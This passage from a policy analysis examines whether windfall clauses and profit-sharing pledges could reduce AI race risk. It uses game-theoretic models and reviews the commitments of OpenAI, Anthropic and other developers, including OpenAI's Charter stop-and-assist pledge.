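A 10% pledge, roughly what O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets would take from profits equal to 2% of GWP, lowers the risk of disaster by little more than one percentage point and leaves the firms slightly worse off. They gain only from pledges above roughly 64%. If they cared more about the causes (a donation enmity of 0.2), the 10% pledge would raise their payoff to 0.595, but the risk would still be about 21%. At least in this model, a clause small enough to sign easily would do little for safety.

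Firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. If enmity is 1 instead of 0.5, the risk without a clause rises to 42%, and firms will pledge everything at any donation enmity up to 0.71. Bova and colleagues sensibly warn policymakers against making the race more dangerous to encourage signing, since the negotiations might fail.

### Early or late?

Bova and colleagues conclude that firms can often agree on a clause more easily after their capabilities are known than before. A late clause can set the pledge at exactly the level the race requires. An early one must cover the closest race that might occur, so only a pledge of the whole prize guarantees full safety. In the two-firm example, the highest donation enmity at which firms will sign averages about 0.59 for late clauses and 0.42 for an early one. They infer that an early clause would last, because firms that would have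 signed late have no reason to leave when they learn their positions in the race.

A leader needs the clause to make its own victory safe when a rival is close behind, but not when it has a comfortable margin. This is consistent with the argument for signing behind a veil of ignorance, according to which a leader loses interest in sharing as its position becomes clear, because that argument concerns leaders with a comfortable margin.

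The inference that early clauses would last is too optimistic. If both firms pledged everything and donation enmity is 0.4, the eventual leader gets 0.6 under the clause. Without it, the leader's payoff would equal its own safety, Δ/*e*, which is above 0.6 whenever its lead is more than 0.3. That happens 72% of the time in the two-firm example, so the leader would usually prefer no clause to the one it signed. With five firms and the other numbers unchanged, the figure is still 44%. The average of 0.59 is flawed for a related reason, because it counts fully safe leaders as willing to sign at any donation enmity up to 0.5, although a clause can only lower their payoff.

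The case for early agreement therefore still holds. Late talks might go well if the race is close, but nobody can count on a close race. Bova and colleagues advise against waiting, because it takes time to draft a clause and recruit every competitor, and because safety research may have to start soon. They also suggest studying clauses that firms could renegotiate. A large early pledge that firms could later reduce to the smallest share needed for full safety would give a firm with a narrow lead less reason to leave, though it would not satisfy one with a large lead.

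Another drawback of late talks is that they require firms to know who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, a 19% risk if each knows only its own, and a 23% risk if each knows both.

### Firms that only want the money

Donation enmity is the most doubtful number in these examples. A chief executive might well value a dollar spent on malaria prevention at 60 cents, but a company that cares only about its shareholders' returns would have a donation enmity near 1, so the clause would hardly change its behavior. Few other models help settle this. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that most of them assume the winner takes all, and mentions the Windfall Clause as one reason that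 AI development need not go that way.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) is one exception, because it gives the loser itself a share of the prize. Two players decide when to deploy AGI, at a cost *I*. With probability *p* it works and is worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that harms each player by *D*. Both suffer the catastrophe no matter who caused it, so *D* cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Each player will therefore try to deploy first whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*p*), however large *D* is.

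Suppose deploying AGI costs 10 and works half the time, and each player loses 100 if it fails. If the winner keeps everything, both players rush to deploy once AGI is worth 20, even though the expected payoff from deploying is negative until AGI is worth 120. Tan calls the range from 20 to 120 the "suicide region." Giving the follower a share makes following more attractive and shrinks the region, which disappears in this example when the share reaches about 45%.

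Tan presents windfall clauses as a way to share the prize like this, but the clause O'Keefe and colleagues proposed pays the public. If the same 45% went to causes that neither player valued, the sharing would not close the region at all, because both players would deploy once AGI was worth 37, even though it would have to be worth 220 to justify the risk.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives more reason to hope that sharing the prize would help if companies want only money. In its model, three labs divide their computing power between capability research, safety and serving customers. The lab that does best commercially wins a prize, and every lab also has an ordinary business that it keeps unless a catastrophe destroys it. In the baseline, the prize makes up half of the industry's total value, the labs put half of their computing power into capability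 research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a deliberately high figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Cutting the prize by two thirds, with the ordinary businesses unchanged, reduces it to a quarter of the total value. The labs then put 8% of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 48.7%.

Sharing the prize can make the race safer even if labs place no value on the donated money, because they gain less by winning and still have the same ordinary business to protect. In the earlier model, firms have nothing else at stake, but real companies have other profits, and their managers have lives to lose. When donation enmity is high, a clause that took a large share of the windfall but left ordinary profits alone would therefore probably do more good than that model implies.

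But the size of the effect depends heavily on assumptions. Even with no contest for the prize, each lab in Gan's model ignores much of the danger that its speed creates for the others. Ending the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a coordinated pace when the baseline risk is 75%, but 69% when it is 25%. These shares also shrink if each lab already counts the full danger of its own research.

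Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion about rival states. When winning brings a smaller advantage, losing control of AI doesn't have to look as harmful for both states to prefer a pause.

Experiments have not yet tested the effect of sharing the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to being behind and to the opponent's actions, which fits a model in which the pressure comes from the follower. But the experiment varied only the risk, not the incentive to win, and the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares people with language models, also varies the risk and keeps the prize fixed at 100.

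### If some firms don't sign

Bova and colleagues assume that every competitor signs. If only the leader made the 62.5% pledge in the late example, the follower could still win and keep everything, so the leader's safety would rise only from 0.5 to 0.57, and its payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.43. If only the follower signed, the leader would get a payoff of 0.75 without giving anything away. It would get the same payoff by signing too, so it would have no reason to join.

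The proposed solution is an assurance contract, a promise that takes effect only if everyone else makes it too. A firm that refuses cannot free-ride on the others, because its refusal cancels the clause for everyone. The leader signs because its payoff is 0.75 with the clause and 0.5 without it.

If the contract takes effect only once every competitor has signed, each of them has a veto. A developer in another country could block the arrangement, and so could a leader too far ahead to need it. A company that entered the race after the signing would raise the same problem. The contract could instead take effect when most of the leading developers have signed, but those developers would then be exposed to rivals that had not.

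The model also assumes that the winner is certain to pay. If firms believed there was only a 50% chance that the winner would honor the pledge, the 62.5% pledge would work like a pledge of about 31%, and the leader's safety would reach 0.64 instead of 1.

Finally, all danger in the model comes from haste, so a team that takes full precautions never causes a disaster. In reality, even a patient developer might not know how to make a very capable AI safe. If full precautions still left a 20% risk, the clause in the late example would cut the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%. Sharing would still be worthwhile, but reducing the remaining risk would take better safety research or a decision not to build the system.

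### Promising to slow down instead

In the models above, companies choose once and cannot react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, they race. When it is high enough, they slow down without a contract, because each would rather both slow down than both face the danger. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

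A public pledge to slow down could matter most in the middle range, where firms would be content to go slowly together and mainly need to believe that their rivals will do it. But Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds. Openness therefore helps when firms can react to each other, even though it makes the one-shot race more dangerous. Their model has no final prize, however. If one firm could win outright, the threat to resume racing later would be a much weaker deterrent.

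Models disagree about how much one company can achieve alone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that ways of committing to caution can help in some conditions. According to the University of Chicago's article *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a company that convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only a little. If one of the three labs adopts the coordinated pace, the others cut their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that a rule binding all three would bring.

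In Gan's model, sharing the prize may also conflict with slowing down. When one lab slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is large compared with their ordinary businesses, but speed up if it is small. In the baseline case, the prize is exactly at the threshold between these two responses. A windfall clause that shrank the prize could therefore lead rivals to speed up when one lab slows slightly, although they would still be going more slowly overall than without the clause.

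In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that does not limit the speed of AI development. Gan expects such an agreement to lower risk only through extra safety work, and expects labs to partly offset that benefit by racing faster. If all three labs raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety work and a common limit on speed, it would be 4%.

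### Who chooses the causes?

The race model assumes that the donation is worth the same to a firm whoever wins. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that the winner's chief executive would control the money, which would give executives more reason to race. A founder who owns 10% of a company would normally have a claim to 10% of its profits. If the company had to donate half its profits, the founder's share would fall to 5%, but the founder might be able to direct the donated half to favored causes. For someone with strong political interests, that could be worth far more than the lost 5%.

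The losers would have more to fear. Under ordinary corporate ownership, a rival executive probably owns some of the winner's shares through an index fund or pension, and so gets a small part of the prize. Larks points out that the clause would take some of this away and give trillions of dollars to a competitor whose politics the executive may detest.

To add this objection to the model, suppose the winner values money given to causes it chooses as much as money it keeps. Sharing then makes the race more dangerous whenever rivals would rather the winner kept the money than gave it to those causes. In the extreme case, where rivals consider the donations as bad as a disaster, the 62.5% pledge in the late example would lower the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.31.

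In the comments, Ben West replied that the chief executive would not control the money, because under the 2020 report's proposal it would go to a trust outside the developer's control. He also suggested letting shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. Larks agreed that this would improve executives' incentives, but thought that for shareholders who already give to charity it might amount to having no clause. Misha Yagudin asked whether board oversight would help. Larks doubted it, because technology founders often hold extra votes or fill their boards with friends.

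Larks conceded that the criticism of the trust was really about how companies seemed likely to implement it. Larks knew of no firm that had set up a legally binding trust, and management would presumably have great influence over the design of any that appeared.

The objection is a good reason to leave the winner no discretion, because competitors care most about how a company would keep its promise to benefit humanity. Larks proposes that companies all name the same beneficiaries in advance, which would considerably reduce the incentive to race. The candidates in the post include the United Nations, the US government and everyone on Earth, through equal cash payments. Equal payments are probably the best of these for safety, because no executive could redirect them and few rivals would find them threatening.

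## What have AI developers actually promised to share?

No frontier developer is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI's profit cap was close to one, but the company dropped it in October 2025 and gave its nonprofit a large block of shares instead. Anthropic has put shares into a charitable fund and matches its employees' donations. Its founders say they will give away most of their own stakes. Google DeepMind appears to have made no such promise.

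### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it could accept donations but could not sell shares. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to pay for its research. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round. Everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

OpenAI said at the time that it expected lower multiples in later rounds, but it has not disclosed the full details of the limits. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites press reports of documents that OpenAI gave to investors. According to these reports, OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive about $100 billion in total. Later investors had their own limits, so the total for all investors was higher.

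The cap worked like a windfall function with two brackets. The nonprofit got very little until investors had received their maximum, and everything after that. It held about 2% of the equity, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plans. A rate of 100% fails O'Keefe and colleagues' test of incentive alignment, because investors who have reached their limit gain nothing from further profit. This mattered less at OpenAI than it would elsewhere, because the nonprofit that would receive that profit also ran the company.

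Investors had good reason to welcome the cap's removal, since it could only raise their returns, so the public's claim depended on the nonprofit's board and on the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would remove the caps, and it completed the change on October 28. The board approved it unanimously, and the attorneys general did not object. The cap had never paid out, because the company was still losing money.

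OpenAI says a conventional structure lets it raise capital and attract talented staff. This is the competitiveness problem that O'Keefe and colleagues worried about. OpenAI had raised billions of dollars and become the best-known AI company in the world with the cap in place, so this isn't conclusive evidence that a capped company can't compete. But five months after removing the cap, OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round.

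### What replaced the cap

The for-profit company is now a public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI Group, whose directors must weigh its mission alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints those directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them now own ordinary shares with no limit on returns.

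The Foundation did much better than early reports suggested. In January 2025 the press put its likely stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company. The shares it eventually received have also risen in value. Not For Private Gain (2026) puts the stake at close to $200 billion, or more carefully at $190 billion, assuming the $122 billion round consisted entirely of new shares, which would have diluted the Foundation to 22.3%.

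Whether the exchange was good for the public depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Let *C* be the most that capped investors could have received, and let *V* be the total the company pays its owners over its lifetime. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* was below *C*. A 26% stake gives it 0.26*V*. The two amounts are equal when 0.74*V* = *C*, so the old terms would have given the nonprofit more if *V* exceeded about 1.35*C*.

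| What the company yields | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5*C* | 0 | 0.13*C* |
| *C* | 0 | 0.26*C* |
| 1.35*C* | 0.35*C* | 0.35*C* |
| 2*C* | *C* | 0.52*C* |
| 10*C* | 9*C* | 2.6*C* |

The nonprofit gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI became enormously successful, in return for a share of more ordinary returns. Suppose there was a 90% chance that OpenAI would yield *C* and a 10% chance that it would yield 10*C*. The old terms would have had a 90% chance of paying nothing, but an average value of 0.9*C*. The 26% stake has an average value of only 0.49*C*. A charity that wants reliable funding might still prefer the stake, but the cap was meant for the unlikely case in which one company earns a vast share of the world's income.

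OpenAI's announcement of the new terms drew much the same complaint. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his view that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. In the simple comparison above, the nonprofit would have received half under the cap if the company yielded 2*C*, so his figure is reasonable for anyone who expects OpenAI to do at least that well.

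The comparison leaves out the nonprofit's earlier 2% holding and the effect of issuing new shares. It also counts a dollar in 2040 as equal to a dollar now. This is unfair to the new terms, because the Foundation can sell shares at any time, but under the old terms it would have had to wait for the caps to fill. Taylor (2025), who chairs both OpenAI boards, emphasizes this advantage in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing that the Foundation now has a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives." Nobody outside OpenAI can say what *C* was. If it was $1 trillion, the cap would have been better for the nonprofit only if OpenAI paid out more than $1.35 trillion.

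The largest omission is the Foundation's warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. It pays off if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times its October 2025 level when the warrant expires in 2040, after 15 years. OpenAI's shares were worth about $500 billion in total in October 2025, so the company would have to be worth at least $5 trillion at expiry. The Foundation gets more shares the further the share price is above the threshold.

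A warrant like this restores some of the Foundation's claim on the gains from extreme success, but OpenAI has said only that the additional equity would be "significant." To match the old terms at 10*C*, the Foundation would need to own 90% of the company. Other shareholders are very unlikely to have agreed to anything like that.

Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed over caution, because the paper describes the condition as a tenfold price rise within 15 years. OpenAI describes the condition as depending only on the price at the end of that period, which would leave the Foundation with a reason to want growth but less reason to hurry. Reaching the threshold in 2029 would bring the Foundation nothing if the price had fallen back by 2040.

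### What the Foundation has spent

The Foundation announced an initial $25 billion commitment, divided between curing diseases and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce AI risks. It did not say when it would spend the money. It had also set up a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community organizations.

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about half a percent of the value of its stake. Not For Private Gain points out that American law would require a private foundation to distribute about 5%, which would be roughly $10 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. At $1 billion a year, the original commitment would take 25 years to fulfill. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March and still had no chief executive in September. It has since announced work on public health data, AI forecasts for small farmers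 and voice technology, but gives no total for its spending.

Some delay is understandable. OpenAI isn't publicly traded yet, and a new charity that tried to give away $10 billion in its first year would probably waste a lot of it. But Sam Altman said in August that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he believes that, the argument for giving money away early is much stronger than for an ordinary charity.

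### The end of the AGI clause

OpenAI also used to reserve AGI for its nonprofit to govern. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI licensed it only "pre-AGI technologies". The nonprofit could in principle have decided not to sell AGI at all if that was better for humanity, a choice that a windfall clause would not give it.

The companies needed a way to tell when AGI had arrived, and the Charter's definition is too vague for a contract worth billions. According to the documents Willison cites, they agreed in 2023 that AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were owed under the cap, about $100 billion. Microsoft would therefore lose its rights to new technology only once that technology could pay those investors in full.

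The restructuring ended this arrangement. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any models an independent panel verified as AGI. Until April 2026, a declaration of AGI would still have ended some of Microsoft's exclusive rights. That month, the companies made Microsoft's license non-exclusive and agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Willison reads that phrase as ending the AGI clause.

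The Foundation can still block a release on safety grounds and replace the company's directors. But it no longer has a special claim to AGI, so it has no right to keep a safe, enormously profitable system out of commercial use.

### Anthropic's fund

On October 18, 2026, a month before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of them to a new Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions possible uses such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations", such as workers affected by AI. The Fund may not use its shares for lobbying or political donations. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the Fund received 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23.

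The board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% increase in its value above a baseline. The baseline is reportedly $83, Anthropic's share price in its initial public offering (IPO), which would put the next step at about $124.50. This is the closest any developer now comes to the rising brackets of the windfall function, because the public's fraction grows as the company does.

The announcement is ambiguous about how fast the Fund's stake grows. Each step could be 50% above the previous one, putting the steps at 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 times the baseline. Or each could add half of the original baseline, putting them at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times. The table shows the stake under both readings, assuming the board adds every increment and there is no dilution.

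| Company's value, as a multiple of the baseline | Stake if each step is 50% above the last | Stake if each step is half the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 9% | 13% |
| 5 | 11% | 21% |
| 10 | 15% | 41% |
| 25 | 19% | Over 100% |

Under the second reading, the Fund would eventually get more than the entire company, so Anthropic presumably means the first or plans to set a cap. It has promised more detail on the milestones in the coming months.

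The Fund has two weaknesses compared with the OpenAI Foundation's stake. First, the board can decide not to add the increments when they become expensive. Second, the Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic chose this form rather than a charity so that it could switch easily between kinds of giving. But moving shares to a subsidiary does not by itself put them beyond the parent's reach, and nobody outside Anthropic owns them until the Fund gives them away. Anthropic has not said when distributions will begin.

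### Anthropic's staff and founders

About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged some of their shares to charity. The company matches these shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which would bring another $53 billion from the company at $95 a share. With the Fund included, the total at that price was $156 billion. It fell to $144 billion a few days later, when the shares closed at $87.64.

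Employees choose the causes, and most can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the money may take longer to reach working charities, because employees can put it in donor-advised funds. These are accounts from which the donor recommends grants, with no minimum annual payout.

The founders' pledge is larger than the Fund but much weaker. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in an essay about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society." Fortune (2026) reported at the time that he and his six cofounders were pledging to donate 80% of their wealth. In October, Anthropic repeated the commitment in its S-1, the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public. The S-1 version covers 80% of the founders' "personal equity in Anthropic", which leaves out anything else they own. The difference is probably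 small for now, since most of what they own is Anthropic stock.

The Anthropic founders' pledges were worth $112 billion at the IPO price, or about 7.5% of the company, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). But Anthropic describes the pledges in its S-1 as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Each founder will decide when to give and to whom, and can withdraw the pledge without breaking any contract. The founders cannot sell most of their shares until well into 2027.

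The founders would lose little power by keeping the promise. Together, the seven hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A founder who keeps just 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the IPO still helps decide how that share votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

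Pollard also cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. That is about 6% of the $617 billion Americans gave to charity in 2025. It would be a large sum from a handful of companies, but far too small to replace the wages of many displaced workers.

### Developers that have promised nothing

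Google DeepMind says its mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity." Its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation, and neither appears to have pledged any part of its AI profits or shares to the public. Meta and xAI don't seem to have made such a pledge either. Yet Alphabet, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, would already owe something under O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets.

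In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares the legal structures of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that all three companies end up putting their finances ahead of their missions when the two conflict. OpenAI's removal of its cap strongly supports her view. Anthropic's Fund is harder to reconcile with it, because Anthropic set aside 5% of its shares just when outside investors were deciding what to pay for the rest. But the Fund also earned the company good publicity at a useful moment, and its cost to shareholders won't be clear until it starts giving shares away.

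### Shares for the public

OpenAI has also suggested that AI companies could give part of their equity to the government. Its April 2026 policy paper proposed a public wealth fund that would start with money from AI companies and make payments to Americans, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) mentioned public wealth funds among the ideas it was willing to develop with governments, but did not commit any of its own shares.

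In July, TechSpot reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, and that Altman and other executives had suggested that the leading American AI companies each do the same. The shares would go into a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays that state's oil dividend. The talks were early and mostly conceptual. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* values OpenAI's 5% at $42.6 billion and finds no indication that Anthropic, Google or Meta had agreed to take part.

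If the government sold a stake of that size and divided the money equally, each American would get about $125. The stake would matter only if OpenAI grew enormously, and then only to Americans, a drawback it shares with a national tax.

It is also unclear who would give up the shares. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not ruled out taking them from the Foundation. In that case, the Foundation's stake would fall from about 22.3% of the company to 17.3%, and OpenAI's gift would come from assets that a charity already owned. If the company issued new shares instead, every owner's stake would shrink, and the Foundation would keep about 21.2%.

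OpenAI may have other reasons for wanting the government as a shareholder. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby raises the possibility that Altman is trying to win over the government and the public. O'Keefe and colleagues listed goodwill and a lower risk of seizure among the reasons for a company to sign a windfall clause, so mixed motives don't count against the idea. However, a government that owns 5% of a company has a financial reason to regulate it gently.

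### How close they come to a windfall clause

The table sets out the terms of each promise, with O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal for comparison.

| Promise | Who gives | Trigger | Amount | Recipient | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause (proposed) | Any company that signs | Profits above 0.1% of GWP | 1% to 50% of profits in each bracket | Independent distributor | Both parties to the contract |
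| OpenAI's profit cap (2019–2025) | Investors | Returns above their limits | Everything above the limits | OpenAI's nonprofit | OpenAI, which removed it |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | OpenAI | None; already transferred | 26%, since diluted | OpenAI Foundation | Foundation can sell; new shares dilute it |
| OpenAI Foundation's warrant | OpenAI | Share price up more than tenfold after 15 years | Undisclosed | OpenAI Foundation | Terms undisclosed |
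| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | None for the first 5%; growth in value for the rest | 5%, plus 2% per step | A subsidiary of Anthropic | Anthropic's board |
| Anthropic's staff donations | Employees and Anthropic | Employee's pledge | Pledged shares plus a match of one to three times | Charities that employees choose | Set by the donation program |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | Seven founders | None | 80% of their shares | Undecided | Each founder |
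| OpenAI's 5% idea | AI companies that agree | None | 5% of shares | US public fund | Not yet agreed |

OpenAI's cap was the most similar, since OpenAI fixed the recipient and the trigger long before anyone knew who would win. But the trigger was a multiple of what investors had put in and did not depend on the size of the world economy. A company that raised enough capital could have earned a windfall by the 2020 definition and still owed the nonprofit nothing.

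Existing stakes can be worth more than a windfall clause. Suppose OpenAI made a profit equal to 2% of GWP, or $2.37 trillion at 2025 levels. Under the 2020 brackets, it would owe $247 billion. If OpenAI paid 21% in corporate tax, the Foundation's 22.3% stake would entitle it to about $417 billion of the after-tax profit. That share would exceed the amount owed under the brackets until profits reached about 8% of GWP. To get the money in cash, the Foundation would have to receive dividends or sell shares.

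The Anthropic Fund, with about 4.7% of the company after the IPO, would be entitled to only $88 billion of the same profits. But if investors valued the company at 20 times its after-tax profits, it would be worth about 25 times the baseline, and the board could have raised the Fund's stake to 19%, which would entitle it to $355 billion a year.

These arrangements differ from the windfall clause mainly in who controls the money. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted an independent distributor. Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company whose shares it holds. Anthropic owns its Fund, and Anthropic's founders will choose their own causes. Larks objected that the windfall clause would put vast sums under the control of the winning company's management. That objection therefore applies better to these arrangements than to the clause.

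This also limits how much the promises can improve safety. In the race model, sharing the prize weakens a competitor's incentive to race only if the competitor values the causes that would receive the money. Anthropic's founders plan to give their fortunes to causes they choose, which gives an OpenAI executive who distrusts them little reason to race less hard.

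## What does OpenAI's stop-and-assist pledge require, and has its trigger been met?

OpenAI pledges in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do," it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project." Gifts of shares don't require a developer to stop competing. The Charter says OpenAI will work out the specifics in case-by-case agreements, and that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." OpenAI doesn't appear to have published anything longer on how the pledge would work.

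The pledge was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, though a news report in April suggested the company had abandoned it. If OpenAI's forecasts are right, at least one rival probably satisfies the example trigger. Whether OpenAI must therefore stop depends on several undefined phrases, and OpenAI decides what they mean.

### Which projects would qualify?

"Value-aligned" presumably means that a project shares OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Most frontier developers profess something similar, so the term would exclude hardly anyone if read loosely, though a strict reading could exclude everyone. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, much prefers a future in which power is spread widely to one in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence. OpenAI could object that any rival about to build AGI is likely to become one of that handful, however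 good its intentions.

OpenAI sets no test for whether a project is "safety-conscious", such as an outside audit or a record free of serious incidents. The term describes an attitude, and a company can worry about safety constantly while running dangerous experiments. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the project must be more careful than OpenAI. That comparison would make the most sense, because helping a less careful rival to win would defeat the pledge's purpose. But OpenAI's directors would then have to announce that a competitor is safer than their own company, which any board would be reluctant to do.

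A "project" could be a company, a government program or perhaps an international consortium. The pledge gives no guidance for when two projects qualify. In March 2026, public rankings placed both Anthropic and Google ahead of OpenAI, and helping either would have meant helping it beat the other.

### How close is close?

The Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work" but does not specify how to measure "most". A system that did every office job better than humans but no physical work might meet the definition if OpenAI counted wages in a rich country, but fall short if OpenAI counted hours worked worldwide.

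The phrase "comes close to building AGI before we do" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the rival is near AGI while OpenAI is not, or that the rival looks likely to finish first with OpenAI close behind. OpenAI's stated reason for the pledge is fear of a rushed race, which only a close competitor can cause. A pledge that applied only when OpenAI was far behind would remove a competitor that the leader had little reason to fear.

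The example trigger is more precise, though OpenAI says only that it "might be" typical. A project meets it when it has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI doesn't say who would make that forecast. Its own staff know little about a rival's unreleased systems. The rival knows more, but it might exaggerate its progress to impress investors or to get OpenAI to stop competing.

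It is also unclear whether "success" means building AGI or building it safely. If a project has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and a 70% chance of making it safe if it does, its chance of building safe AGI in that time is 42%. The project would meet the trigger only if "success" means building AGI, whether or not it is safe.

The trigger also leaves out OpenAI's own chance of reaching AGI, which affects how likely the rival is to finish first. Suppose that each developer has a constant chance of reaching AGI in any given month, independent of the other's progress. If the rival has an even chance of reaching it within *r* years and OpenAI within *o* years, the rival's chance of success within two years is 1 − 2^(−2/*r*), and its chance of finishing first is *o*/(*r* + *o*).

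| Rival has an even chance within | OpenAI has an even chance within | Rival succeeds within two years | Rival finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 1 year | 60% | 40% |
| 1.5 years | 2 years | 60% | 57% |
| 1.5 years | 6 years | 60% | 80% |
| 3 years | 6 years | 37% | 67% |

If OpenAI has an even chance of building AGI within one year and a rival has an even chance within a year and a half, the rival meets the trigger even though OpenAI is more likely to get there first. If the rival had made the same pledge, OpenAI's 75% chance of success within two years would trigger it too, and each company would have to stop and help the other. If the rival instead has an even chance within three years and OpenAI within six, the rival is twice as likely to win, but the trigger doesn't apply because AGI is still too far away.

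A workable trigger would therefore require the rival to be both near AGI and clearly ahead, and OpenAI would have to specify how far ahead. A company seems unlikely to stop competing because its rival has a 57% chance of finishing first, but if it waited until that chance reached 80%, it would sacrifice little by stopping.

### Stopping and assisting

To "stop competing" could mean closing the whole business or ending only the work aimed at AGI. Since the stated worry is about haste, the most natural reading is that OpenAI would stop training more capable models. It could then keep selling ChatGPT, although the leader would still have to compete with it for customers and computing power. The pledge also doesn't say whether OpenAI could start again if the leader stopped making progress or became reckless.

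The help could include researchers, model weights (the numbers that a trained AI consists of), money or computing power. Computing power would be worth a great deal, since OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 specialized chips at a single site in Texas, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). The Charter doesn't limit the help to safety work, but OpenAI described the clause in its 2023 post on planning for AGI as being about helping other organizations "to advance safety". If OpenAI took that description literally, it could lend out a few safety researchers and keep its chips.

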